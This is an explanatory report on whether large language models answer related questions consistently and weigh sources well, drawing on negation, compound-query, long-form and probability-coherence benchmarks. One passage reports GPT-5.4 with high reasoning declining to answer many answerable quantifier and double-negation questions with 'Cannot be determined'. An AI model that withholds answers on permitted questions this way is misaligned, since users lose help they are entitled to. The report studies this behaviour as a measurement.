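# Logical consistency and source-quality judgement in large language models

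## The two skills and how a text predictor answers questions

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. They underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which many people now use to learn about medicines, laws or history. This use requires two skills of a model. Logical consistency means giving answers to related questions that can all be true together. Source-quality judgement means telling good evidence from bad and basing answers on the good evidence.

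A question about statins, the drugs that lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol, needs both skills. Suppose someone asks a model whether statins cause memory loss, and a search system gives it two web pages. One repeats the warning on the drug's American label. The US Food and Drug Administration changed that label in 2012 because of anecdotal reports from people already taking statins, according to Halpern's *Why Patients Fear Statins Will Affect Their Memory* (2026). The new wording noted rare reports of forgetfulness and memory loss, which were generally not serious and cleared up a median of three weeks after the patient stopped the drug. The other page is a University of Oxford news release, *Statins do not cause the majority of side effects* (2026), about a pooled analysis of 23 large randomised trials. Nineteen of them, with 123,940 participants, compared a statin with a placebo. In both groups,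 0.2% of people reported cognitive or memory impairment each year.

Strictly speaking, the two pages do not contradict each other. The label records that some people on statins reported memory trouble, and the trials show that people on dummy tablets report it just as often. The conflict arises when a reader or a web page takes "reported" to mean "caused". A model that judges the evidence properly will answer that there is no good reason to think statins cause memory loss.

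Later the user asks the same model, "Is it false that statins cause memory loss?" The model answered no before, so to be consistent it must now answer yes. The exact wording matters. "Isn't it true that statins cause memory loss?" also contains a negation, but in ordinary English it invites agreement, and a model that says yes may be deferring to the questioner. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore pairs "Is it true that" with "Is it false that", so that neither form pushes the model toward a particular answer.

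### The prediction objective

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

Training shapes the probabilities. In next-token prediction, a developer takes a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) so that the tokens that really did come next receive high probability. The adjustments push down a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. As *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) defines it, the loss adds up one contribution from every token of every document:

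$$L(\theta) = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\sum_{t=1}^{T_d} -\log P_\theta(w_{d,t}\mid w_{d,1},\dots,w_{d,t-1})$$

Here $d$ runs over the $D$ documents in the collection and $t$ over the $T_d$ tokens of document $d$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigned to $w_{d,t}$, the token in position $t$, based on the earlier tokens of the same document. Only these probabilities contribute to the loss. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6.

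So the formula has no term for truth. The loss falls when the model gets better at predicting a page that blames statins for memory loss, and it falls in just the same way for a page that clears them. There is no term for agreement between separate answers either, since each token's contribution depends only on what came before it in its own document. Nor is there one for reliability: token for token, a trial report in *The Lancet* and a forum post count alike. (Developers do choose which texts go into the collection, and can include the better ones several times over, but they make that choice outside the formula.)

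A model trained this way can still learn something about truth, because predicting text well requires knowledge of what the text is about. *PretrainRL* (2026) makes this point about factual knowledge, and adds that the learned probabilities reflect imbalances in the data, such as some facts being stated more often than others. It is still disputed whether consistency and the ability to judge source quality also emerge as by-products of this training.

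### From text predictor to product

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as approximating the distribution of the text it learned from. A base model continues documents. When given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because web pages do both.

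The chat assistants people use have all gone through some form of post-training, which turns a text predictor into something people can talk to. Developers train the model further on instructions, on human preferences between answers, or on tasks with checkable results. Some also make reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. They usually learn this by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success).

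A trained model can answer a question using stored knowledge, which is what it can recall from its weights alone, and context, which is the text it receives at the time (the question, the conversation so far and any documents). Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching documents with a search system and adding them to the context before the model answers. Developers of medical systems use it because training data can be inconsistent or out of date, but *Contradictions in Context* (2025) points out that it then matters whether the fetched documents are relevant and agree with one another. Because a model's weights stay fixed after training while facts change, new documents will eventually contradict some of its stored knowledge.

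Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a contradiction between two documents in the context or between a document and a model's stored knowledge. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both kinds with the question of whether coffee helps people lose weight. A model's stored answer is yes, one passage supports that answer, and another contradicts it.

Kassner (2025), in *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models*, uses the word "beliefs" for what a model holds true, partly because "knowledge" would imply that the beliefs are correct. Under this deliberately simple definition, a model believes a statement if it generates the statement or answers yes when asked whether it is true. This report uses "belief" in the same sense, or for the probability a model states, without assuming anything about an inner life.

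### Consistent, accurate, or both

*BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022), a set of consistency tests, defines logical consistency as making decisions without logical contradiction. It divides this into four rules. Negating a statement should reverse the answer. Symmetric relations should hold in both directions, so if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. Transitive relations should hold across steps, so if a spaniel is a dog and a dog is an animal, then a spaniel is an animal. The fourth rule, that two texts with the same label should keep that label when joined, belongs more to text classification than to logic. *BECEL* treats agreement across paraphrases separately, as semantic consistency, though conflicting answers to two wordings of the same question cannot both be true.

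A model can be consistent without being right. Kassner gives the example of a model that believes that poodles are birds, that birds have wings, and that poodles have wings. The reasoning is valid, but poodles are dogs, not birds. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never contradict itself. However, a model that is always right is always consistent, because true statements cannot contradict one another.

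A model that is mostly right can still contradict itself, and its accuracy alone doesn't determine how often. Jang and colleagues construct an example with ten yes/no questions and their ten negations. The model answers eight questions in each set correctly, so its accuracy is 80% on both. But the errors fall on different items, so the answers contradict each other in four of the ten pairs. If the two errors in each set had fallen on the same items, the model would have been consistently wrong on those two items and never contradicted itself. This is because a pair of yes/no answers is contradictory exactly when only one of them is wrong. Error rates of 20% on both sets are therefore compatible with any contradiction rate from zero to 40%.

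The gap also appears in real models. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four logical or grammatical rewrites. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but completed only 60.3% of the families without a mistake.

Gu and Chen call that second figure family consistency, but it requires every answer in a family to be correct as well as consistent with the others. A family of five matching errors would therefore count as inconsistent. The added requirement hardly matters for GPT-5.4-mini. It missed the base question in only 1.1% of families, so in at least 38.6% of families it answered the base question correctly and at least one rewrite incorrectly. For a less accurate model, the figure could be well below the share of families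 whose answers simply agree.

Open-ended questions have more correct answers when negated, since nearly any city other than Madrid correctly answers "What is not the capital of Spain?" In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions like this. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

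### Using a source

Source quality is how far a document's origin, method and internal evidence justify believing what it says. Of the two statin pages, the label has the stronger origin, since a national regulator backs it, while the Oxford page is a university's publicity for its own research. But the Oxford page has better evidence because it reports randomised comparisons with a placebo, whereas the label's warning grew out of anecdotes with no comparison group. A credibility cue is a feature that suggests reliability, such as a publisher's name, a formal style or a quoted statistic. These cues are often right, but a model that trusted the most official-looking source would reach the wrong conclusion about statins.

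To answer well from documents, a system has to find them, judge their quality, and adjust its answer accordingly. It can fail at any of these steps. For statins, judging quality includes noticing that one page is based on a study with a control group. A model might correctly describe the label's warning as anecdotal when asked about it, but still open its reply to the original question with "Yes, statins can cause memory loss". Zhang and colleagues note that most work on retrieval in medicine has focused on finding documents relevant to the question, with only some attempts to take their quality into account.

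Zhang and colleagues supply the documents themselves, so the model doesn't have to find them. Their test has 920 items, each a health question with two real documents that take opposite sides. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 77.5% correctly with no document, 97.5% with only the correct document and 64.5% with only the incorrect one. Given both, it scored 94.5% when the correct document came first and 81.1% when it came second. The order doesn't affect the quality of either document, so at least that 13-point difference has some other cause.

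The scores are weaker evidence of skill at judging sources than they seem, though. A document counts as "correct" if its conclusion is right, regardless of its evidence. In the coffee example, the correct document recommends green coffee before or after meals. A model could do well on such items by checking each document against what it already knows. The prompt also told the model to answer from the documents supplied, so when the only document was incorrect, a model that followed it was partly just following instructions.

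### One claim in two versions

People who doubt that language models can be sources of knowledge often treat two claims as one. The training claim is that next-token prediction does not teach logical consistency or source-quality judgement. The product claim is that the models people use today lack these skills.

Either claim could be true without the other. If post-training supplies the skills that pretraining leaves out, the training claim is true and the product claim is false. If pretraining does teach the skills but post-training damages them, the product claim is true and the training claim is false. This second case is plausible. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give a point for a correct guess and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to score well on them encourage confident guessing.

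Tests of chat products bear on the product claim, and *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) comes close to the statin case. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues gave eight models the abstracts of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in a positive and a negative wording, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then judged which conclusion each answer drew from the evidence. The paired answers agreed 72.0% of the time, while two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time. Changing the wording therefore lowered agreement by about four points, and most of the disagreement occurred without it. Some of the pairs were also not true opposites. A model can say yes both when asked whether studies show that a treatment does good and when asked whether studies show that it does harm, without contradicting itself, because both kinds of study can exist.

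Results like these also depend on the product tested and its settings. On Gu and Chen's family measure, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 60.3% to 85.4% when its reasoning effort was set to high, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%. Gu and Chen leave open whether reinforcement learning explains the uneven effects of reasoning that they found. Testing finished products is unlikely to settle this, because each product combines the effects of pretraining, post-training and a good deal of engineering. Testing a base model excludes the effects of post-training, but it doesn't separate the effects of the training objective from those of the particular training texts.

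To test the claim about training, researchers have to control the training, and one way to do this is mathematically. Kalai and colleagues show that fitting a model to text can produce errors even if the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their argument applies to any method that fits a distribution of text, not only next-token prediction, and it covers false statements but not contradictions or sources.

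The other route is to train a small model from scratch on text the experimenter has written, so that every fact and rule in it is known. In work collected in Kassner's thesis, researchers built artificial sets of facts that obeyed a logical rule, held back some of the implied facts, and tested whether the model could infer them. It learned equivalence and implication. With symmetry, inversion and negation, it scored well on the held-back facts but applied the rules unreliably, and it struggled to chain two facts together. This method lets researchers trace a model's inferences to its training text. But these models learned by filling in masked words, with text visible on both sides of the gap, so the results apply to next-token prediction only by analogy.

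## Contradictory answers to logically related questions

To test a model's logical consistency, researchers start with a claim, use rules of logic to derive further questions from it, ask the model each one separately, and check whether all the answers can be true together. The check needs no answer key, because a person who knows nothing about the subject can still see that two answers conflict.

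### The rules behind the tests

In the table below, $A(p)$ is 1 if the model answers yes when asked whether the claim $p$ is true, and 0 if it answers no. The symbols $\neg$, $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\to$ stand for "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then".

| Rule | Constraint on the answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $A(\neg p) = 1 - A(p)$ | Yes to "Are whales mammals?" requires no to "Is it false that whales are mammals?" |
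| Double negation | $A(\neg\neg p) = A(p)$ | Yes to "Are whales mammals?" requires yes to "Is it false that whales are not mammals?" |
| Conjunction | $A(p \wedge q) = \min(A(p), A(q))$ | Yes to "Are whales mammals?" and no to "Do whales lay eggs?" require no to "Are whales mammals that lay eggs?" |
| Disjunction | $A(p \vee q) = \max(A(p), A(q))$ | The same two answers require yes to "Are whales mammals, or do they lay eggs, or both?" |
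| Implication | If $A(p \to q) = 1$ and $A(p) = 1$, then $A(q) = 1$ | A model that accepts "If whales are mammals, they breathe air" and "Whales are mammals" must accept "Whales breathe air" |
| Contrapositive | $A(p \to q) = A(\neg q \to \neg p)$ | "If an animal is a whale, it is a mammal" and "If an animal is not a mammal, it is not a whale" require the same answer |

*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) bases its measures on "not", "and" and "or" alone, because those three are enough to express any statement in propositional logic (the logic of whole claims joined by such words). In that logic, "if $p$ then $q$" means "not $p$, or $q$", so it is true whenever $p$ is false, though few people use "if" that way. The implication rule in the table avoids this problem because it applies only once the model has accepted $p$.

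### How far consistency falls behind accuracy

CRTBench, a set of question families that Gu and Chen published in July 2026, combines several of these rules. Its 1,750 questions fall into seven categories of 50 families each, from simple if-then arguments to stacked negations. In one family, the premises are that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, and the question is whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the first premise with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The double-negation version changes the question to "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" Another version, "Is the ground not wet?", changes the right answer from yes to no.

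The remaining version is a control that puts the question in the passive voice: "Is the ground made wet?" This changes the grammar but is meant to keep the logic the same, so a model that fails on any unfamiliar wording should also fail here.

Gu and Chen let the models answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and set randomness to zero for every model except o4-mini, which has no such setting. Every model scored lower on whole families than on base questions. This is nearly unavoidable because a family fails if one of its five answers is wrong.

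A fairer comparison assumes that each of the five answers is correct as often as the answer to the base question, and that errors are independent. GPT-5.4-mini would then complete $0.989^5$, or 94.6%, of the families, but it completed 60.3%. The third column of this table repeats the calculation for the other models; the remaining figures come from Gu and Chen.

| Model, April 2026 | Base questions correct | Families expected from random slips | Families actually correct |
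|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning off | 98.9% | 94.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 98.9% | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 69.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 85.4% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 93.2% | 96.9% |

Only the two OpenAI models with reasoning switched off are less consistent than they would be if their errors were random. The models in the other five rows are more consistent, which suggests that a model that gets one version of a question wrong tends to get the others in the family wrong too. So a gap between accuracy and family consistency is not enough to show that a model handles logic badly. Claude Sonnet 4 has a gap of eight points and is still more consistent than expected from its accuracy alone.

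For GPT-5.4-mini, the explanation is that some rewrites are much harder than the base question. It scored 72.4% on contrapositives and 84.6% on double negations, against 94.6% on the rewrites that reverse the answer and 98.7% on the passive voice. Multiplying those four scores gives about 57%, close to the 60.3% it achieved, though the match is rough because not every family contains all four rewrites. The model's errors therefore look fairly independent of one another, but far more common on contrapositives and double negations.

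The passive-voice control supports Gu and Chen's view that logic, rather than rewording in general, causes GPT-5.4-mini's trouble, but it doesn't support this for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.3% on the passive, lower than on contrapositives, double negations or reversed questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as badly on the passive as on the contrapositive. The control is also imperfect because "Is the ground made wet?" is odd English, and a careful reader might take it to ask whether something is wetting the ground.

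### What reasoning fixes and what it breaks

At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini improved most on contrapositives, where its score rose to 94.5%. Prompting it to think step by step while reasoning was off raised family consistency by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

GPT-5.4 completed 86.6% of families both with reasoning off and with high reasoning effort, but it failed mostly in different categories. The category percentages work out to 47 failed families in each setting. With reasoning off, 25 of the 47 were nested negations, questions like whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. High reasoning effort cut those failures to three, but failures on quantifiers, words such as "all" and "some", rose from four families to 40. Excluding the quantifier category, GPT-5.4 completed 97.7% of families with high reasoning effort and 85.7% with reasoning off.

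The quantifier failures all involve excessive caution. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and none of those answers matched the answer key. With reasoning off, it gave that answer five times.

Part of this could be a difference in logical convention. In modern logic, "All unicorns have horns" is true even though there are no unicorns, so it does not follow that some unicorn has a horn. If any of the questions depend on a step from "all" to "some", a model that does not take that step is applying a stricter convention than the answer key. A stricter convention wouldn't explain everything, though. GPT-5.4 declined to answer 38 of the 50 double negations but only 24 of the 50 base questions, so in at least 14 families it answered the base question but treated the equivalent double negation as having no answer.

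CRTBench's questions come from templates, and Gu and Chen checked them by hand but did not measure agreement between reviewers. The results show which logical forms a model handles poorly. They don't measure how often users will run into contradictions, since few people ask questions involving triple negations.

### A single "not"

Many models also mishandle the single negations found in ordinary questions. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) gave models a passage and asked a question about it in positive and negated forms. One passage describes how Jimi Hendrix set his guitar on fire at the Monterey Pop Festival in 1967. Mistral 7B, a small open model, correctly answered "Jimi Hendrix" when asked who set fire to his guitar there, but gave the same answer when asked who did *not*. It had found the right fact in the passage, so ignorance can't explain the error.

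Kim and colleagues call this negation blindness and measure it as

$$\text{BLD} = \frac{|V_{pos} \cap V_{neg}|}{|Q|}$$

where $Q$ is the set of all the questions, $V_{pos}$ contains those whose positive form the model answers correctly, and $V_{neg}$ contains those whose negated form gets the very same answer. They tried yes/no questions, multiple choice, filling in a blank and free answers. Among four models from 2023 and 2024, the lowest score was 26%, for Claude 3.5 Haiku on free answers, and the highest was 68%, for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple choice.

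The score's denominator includes questions that a model gets wrong in their positive form, which can never add to the score, so weaker models can look better than they should. On yes/no questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score at 30.9%, just below Mistral 7B at 31.7%, and Kim and colleagues concluded that it suffered least from the problem. But GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 75.8% of the positive questions correctly, while Mistral 7B answered 91.0% correctly. Among the positive questions each model answered correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored the negation in 41% of cases and Mistral 7B in 35%.

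Larger models do better. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the score fell on all four kinds of question as the models grew from 8 billion to 405 billion weights, dropping from 67.7% to 30.6% on multiple choice. Training a model to reason at length also helped. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 17.4% on free answers, compared with 46.9% for the ordinary version, and lost less than three points of accuracy on the positive questions.

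Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, also found that larger models handle negation more consistently, whereas Truong and colleagues (2023) had found that size made almost no difference. The 2025 study gave models a short text and two statements that differed only in a "not", so that exactly one followed from the text. A model that handles the negation correctly must accept one and reject the other. The team wrote 2,600 such pairs about facts from Wikipedia and 6,261 about everyday scenes, corrected the English by hand, and translated everything into Czech, German and Ukrainian. Across nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the larger ones were generally more likely to give opposite answers to the two statements. The trend was strong for the Wikipedia facts and weaker for the everyday scenes. It also had exceptions, such as the 22-billion-parameter Mistral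 model, which did worse than the 12-billion-parameter one on several of the sets.

Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the older one because of which models they chose and how much fine-tuning those models had received. All nine were instruction-tuned. The study therefore shows that size helps instruction-tuned models, but not how much it would help base models.

Yoon and colleagues' 2026 results show that newer systems still have this problem. A result from Kim and colleagues may help explain why models repeat the answer that a negation rules out. The models they tested ignored negations more often when the correct answer to the positive question was someone or something famous. For Llama 3.1, the gap between the most obscure quarter of answers and the most popular was 31 points. Kim and colleagues think a strong link between a question's subject and a well-known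 name acts as a shortcut, so the model gives that name whether or not the question contains a "not".

### Questions joined by "and" and "or"

A model can also contradict itself by giving one answer to a compound question and incompatible answers to its parts. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with facts from knowledge graphs. These are databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Vietnam, capital, Hanoi). They put relevant facts into the context so the models did not have to rely on stored knowledge.

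In one case, Llama 2 7B accepted the combined statement that Brazil takes part in artistic gymnastics and that artistic gymnastics was a sport at the 2012 Summer Olympics. Both parts are true. When asked about each part separately, the model accepted the one about the Olympics but rejected the one about Brazil.

Their measure for longer queries extends the rules for "and" and "or". Logicians can rewrite any compound claim $q$ as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a group of simple facts (or denials of facts) joined by "and". If $e_{ij}$ is the $j$-th simple fact in the $i$-th group, a consistent model satisfies

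$$A(q) = \bigvee_{i} \bigwedge_{j} A(e_{ij})$$

A model is consistent on a query if its answer to the whole question matches the result of combining its answers to the parts. The consistency score is the share of queries that meet this condition.

Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, scored 67% on "and" queries and 73% on "or" queries built from the Freebase database. On queries of the form "$p$, and either $q$ or $r$", it scored 63%. The model also changed its answer about one time in six when Ghosh and colleagues swapped the two halves of an "and" or an "or" query, which can't affect the query's truth.

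A model can get a high consistency score even when most of its answers are wrong. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, was 78% consistent on "and" queries from another database, NELL, but only 33% of its answers were correct. The rules for "and" and "or" are easy to satisfy by accident, since a model that said yes to everything would never break them. Such a model would break the negation rule every time, because it would say yes to both a claim and its opposite.

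Ghosh and colleagues negated a true fact by replacing its object with a wrong one, rather than by inserting a "not". The negation of "Vietnam's capital is Hanoi", for example, was a claim that the capital is Sorkh Qaleh, a place in Iran. Llama 2 13B scored 81% for consistency on Freebase pairs like this. Two noes count as inconsistent in this score, but they don't contradict each other, since the capital could be a third place. Two yeses do conflict, because a country normally has one capital.

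### Harder tests of what can be true together

The models in that study are small and old, though fine-tuning on such queries made even them more consistent. Current models do much better. In *LogiConBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider the older consistency tests, including those of Ghosh and colleagues, nearly exhausted because the best models now exceed 95% accuracy on them. These models include GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, both from 2025.

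Chen and colleagues' replacement tests whether a model can work out which combinations of statements could be true together, rather than whether it keeps its own answers consistent. A program generates sets of two to five statements, such as "$p$ or not $u$", and turns them into English with randomly chosen words, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. In the easier task, the model sees each statement labelled true or false and decides whether the labels are compatible. In the harder one, it lists every compatible set of labels.

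With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 judged 93% of label sets correctly for two statements and 90% for five. Some weaker models detected almost no contradictions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, without examples, identified only 2.4% of the incompatible sets of five. On the listing task, GPT-5 ranked first among 14 models, but its complete list was right only 34% of the time on average, falling from 41% with two statements to 16% with five. A single omission makes a list wrong, and five statements have 32 possible sets of labels. With partial credit, GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.83 out of 1.

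The 41% for two statements is strangely low, since a model that judged each of the four possible sets of labels with 93% accuracy would get all four right about 75% of the time. Listing sets may be harder than checking them, but the answer key may also contain errors. The manuscript of *LogiConBench* submitted for review (Chen et al., 2026) includes a worked example that accepts "$p$" as true while "$p$ or not $u$" is false, which is impossible. One of its tables also contains accuracies above 100%.

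The method described there has a more general weakness, because the program links statements in a chain and checks only whether neighbours are compatible. For example, if "It is raining and cold" is true, then "It is not raining, or it is cold" must also be true, because it is cold. But the chain between them runs through "It is raining" and "It is not raining", which don't mention the cold, so the program would accept the first statement as true and the second as false. If the published answer key contains such errors, a model that reasons correctly loses marks for it, and the 34% understates what GPT-5 can do.

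### The same fact in a short and a long answer

People rarely ask a model about contrapositives, but they often ask it for an explanation or a biography, where each sentence depends on a fact they could have asked about separately. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests whether a model states a fact the same way in a short answer and a long one. Its benchmark, SLAQ, has 600 long queries, each asking for five facts about a topic from Wikipedia, and 3,000 short questions asking for the same facts one at a time. Half the topics come from heavily viewed pages and half from rarely visited ones. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers, and its marks matched a human marker's on 92% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones.

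The test covered 16 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. For nearly every model, the short and long answers were either both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the facts. On most of the remaining facts, the model answered the short question correctly but got the fact wrong in the long answer.

That measure misses some contradictions. The First Punic War ended in 241 BCE. If a model gives the end date as 243 BCE in a short answer and 241 AD in a long one, both are wrong, so ul Islam and colleagues count the pair as aligned. They chose this definition to separate facts that a model doesn't know from facts that it knows but fails to produce. Every model got more facts wrong in both formats than right in both, so many such conflicts could have gone uncounted.

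Because the 16 models had such similar scores, ul Islam and colleagues consider this level of agreement an intrinsic property of modern language models that greater size won't improve. But their largest model has 12 billion weights, and the improvement in Kim and colleagues' negation tests came from models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights.

Within the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Ul Islam and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of handling several requests at once, but the questions themselves might explain some of it. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the five questions for each topic from a Wikipedia article, and if it tended to start with the basics and move on to details, the later facts would be harder in any format.

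They also found that correct answers and errors come in streaks. A model got the next fact right 57% of the time after four correct facts, and 24% of the time after three wrong ones. An early mistake may well lead a model into further mistakes, as earlier work on "snowballing" errors had suggested. But streaks would appear even if no fact influenced the next, because the topics range from famous to obscure, and a model that gets four facts right about a subject probably knows it well.

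Ul Islam and colleagues tested whether four small Qwen models use the same components to produce short and long answers. They switched off individual components and recorded which ones mattered for each answer. When a model was right in both formats, the sets of important components overlapped slightly more (0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it was right in only one (0.27). By combining several such measures, they could predict which of the two cases a fact belonged to about three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing. For some facts, a correct short answer and a failed long one therefore seem to come from partly different computations in the same model.

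## Incoherent probabilities and belief updates

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how confident a model is. Someone asking about a drug's side effects may need to know whether "yes" means 55% or 99%, so researchers also test the probabilities that models give. These can contradict each other, just as answers can. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability.

### The rules for degrees of confidence

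In this table, $P(A)$ is the probability a model gives to claim $A$, and $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability it gives to $B$ assuming $A$ is true.

| Rule | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $P(A) + P(\neg A) = 1$ | 70% for rain requires 30% for no rain |
| Conjunction | $\max(P(A) + P(B) - 1,\ 0) \le P(A \wedge B) \le \min(P(A), P(B))$ | 70% for rain and 60% for wind require between 30% and 60% for both |
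| Conditional probability | $P(A \wedge B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$ | 70% for rain, and 50% for wind if it rains, require 35% for both |
| Bayes' rule | $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | Those two figures and 60% for wind require 58% for rain if it is windy |

Bayes' rule follows from the rule above it because both sides of Bayes' rule equal $P(A \wedge B)$. When every probability is 0 or 1, the negation and conjunction rules become the rules for yes-or-no answers.

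### What a contradiction costs in bets

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to an event and 0.55 to its negation. We can treat each probability as the price, in dollars, at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The model would pay $1.15 for both tickets. Exactly one ticket wins, so the model gets back $1 and is certain to lose $0.15. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, someone could make a certain profit by buying both tickets from the model.

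A set of bets that wins in every outcome is a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee:

$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\|b\|_1 \le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

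Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for event $i$, and $b_i$ is the amount bet on that event (negative for a bet against it). $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor may stake 1 in total and chooses the bets that give the highest payoff in the worst outcome.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55 to two claims, exactly one of which must be true. A bettor who bets against both at those probabilities, with a stake of half a unit on each, is guaranteed a profit of 0.075 units. This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent, because lowering each by 0.075, to 0.525 and 0.475, would make them add up to 1. The bets are hypothetical, and the profit can be calculated without knowing which claim is true.

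### Marking forecasts before the outcome is known

Being able to check consistency without knowing the right answer matters most for forecasting. Researchers can't score a prediction about 2035 for accuracy until then, but they can check today whether it fits the model's other predictions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran such checks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. For example, they asked for the probability that women would hold over half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and then for the probability that women would hold half or fewer. The two probabilities should sum to 1, so the violation score is the distance between their sum and 1. The researchers called a violation strong if its score was above 0.2.

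GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of the negation pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap was much smaller on Bayes' rule, where the rates were 58.8% for GPT-4 and 68.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fluri and colleagues suggested that complicated checks might continue to expose failures as models improve. However, some of the difference between GPT-4's two rates comes from the scoring. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as a strong violation.

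Because each rule had its own scale, the scores were hard to combine. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, gave ten checks a common unit, again a trader's guaranteed profit, but in a market where prices move on a logarithmic scale. For negation the profit is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(\neg A))} + \sqrt{(1-P(A))\,P(\neg A)}\right)$$

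The pair 0.60 and 0.55 scores 0.023. The logarithms raise the score for errors near certainty. The probabilities 0.50 and 0.60 miss a total of 1 by 0.10 and score about 0.01. The probabilities 0.89 and 0.01 miss by the same amount but score 0.057, because the first implies an 11% chance of the outcome to which the second gives 1%. Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. By this standard OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation checks.

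### Does coherence go with accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether their score could serve as a proxy for accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

Among the forecasters tested, more coherent ones were usually more accurate. The combined betting score had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from prediction websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. These correlations are only slightly stronger than those for the error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, which were 0.55 and 0.38. Correlations varied widely between individual checks. The conditional probability check reached 0.92 and 0.71, while the negation check went from 0.60 on the first set to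 −0.36 on the second. One possible reason is that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who said 50% every time would never break the negation rule, but would break the conditional one, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship between coherence and accuracy. They asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges. Each model answered 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, with every question in a separate session. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.91). The accuracy ranking is less reliable than the coherence ranking because the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216 and some models may have seen the outcomes in training.

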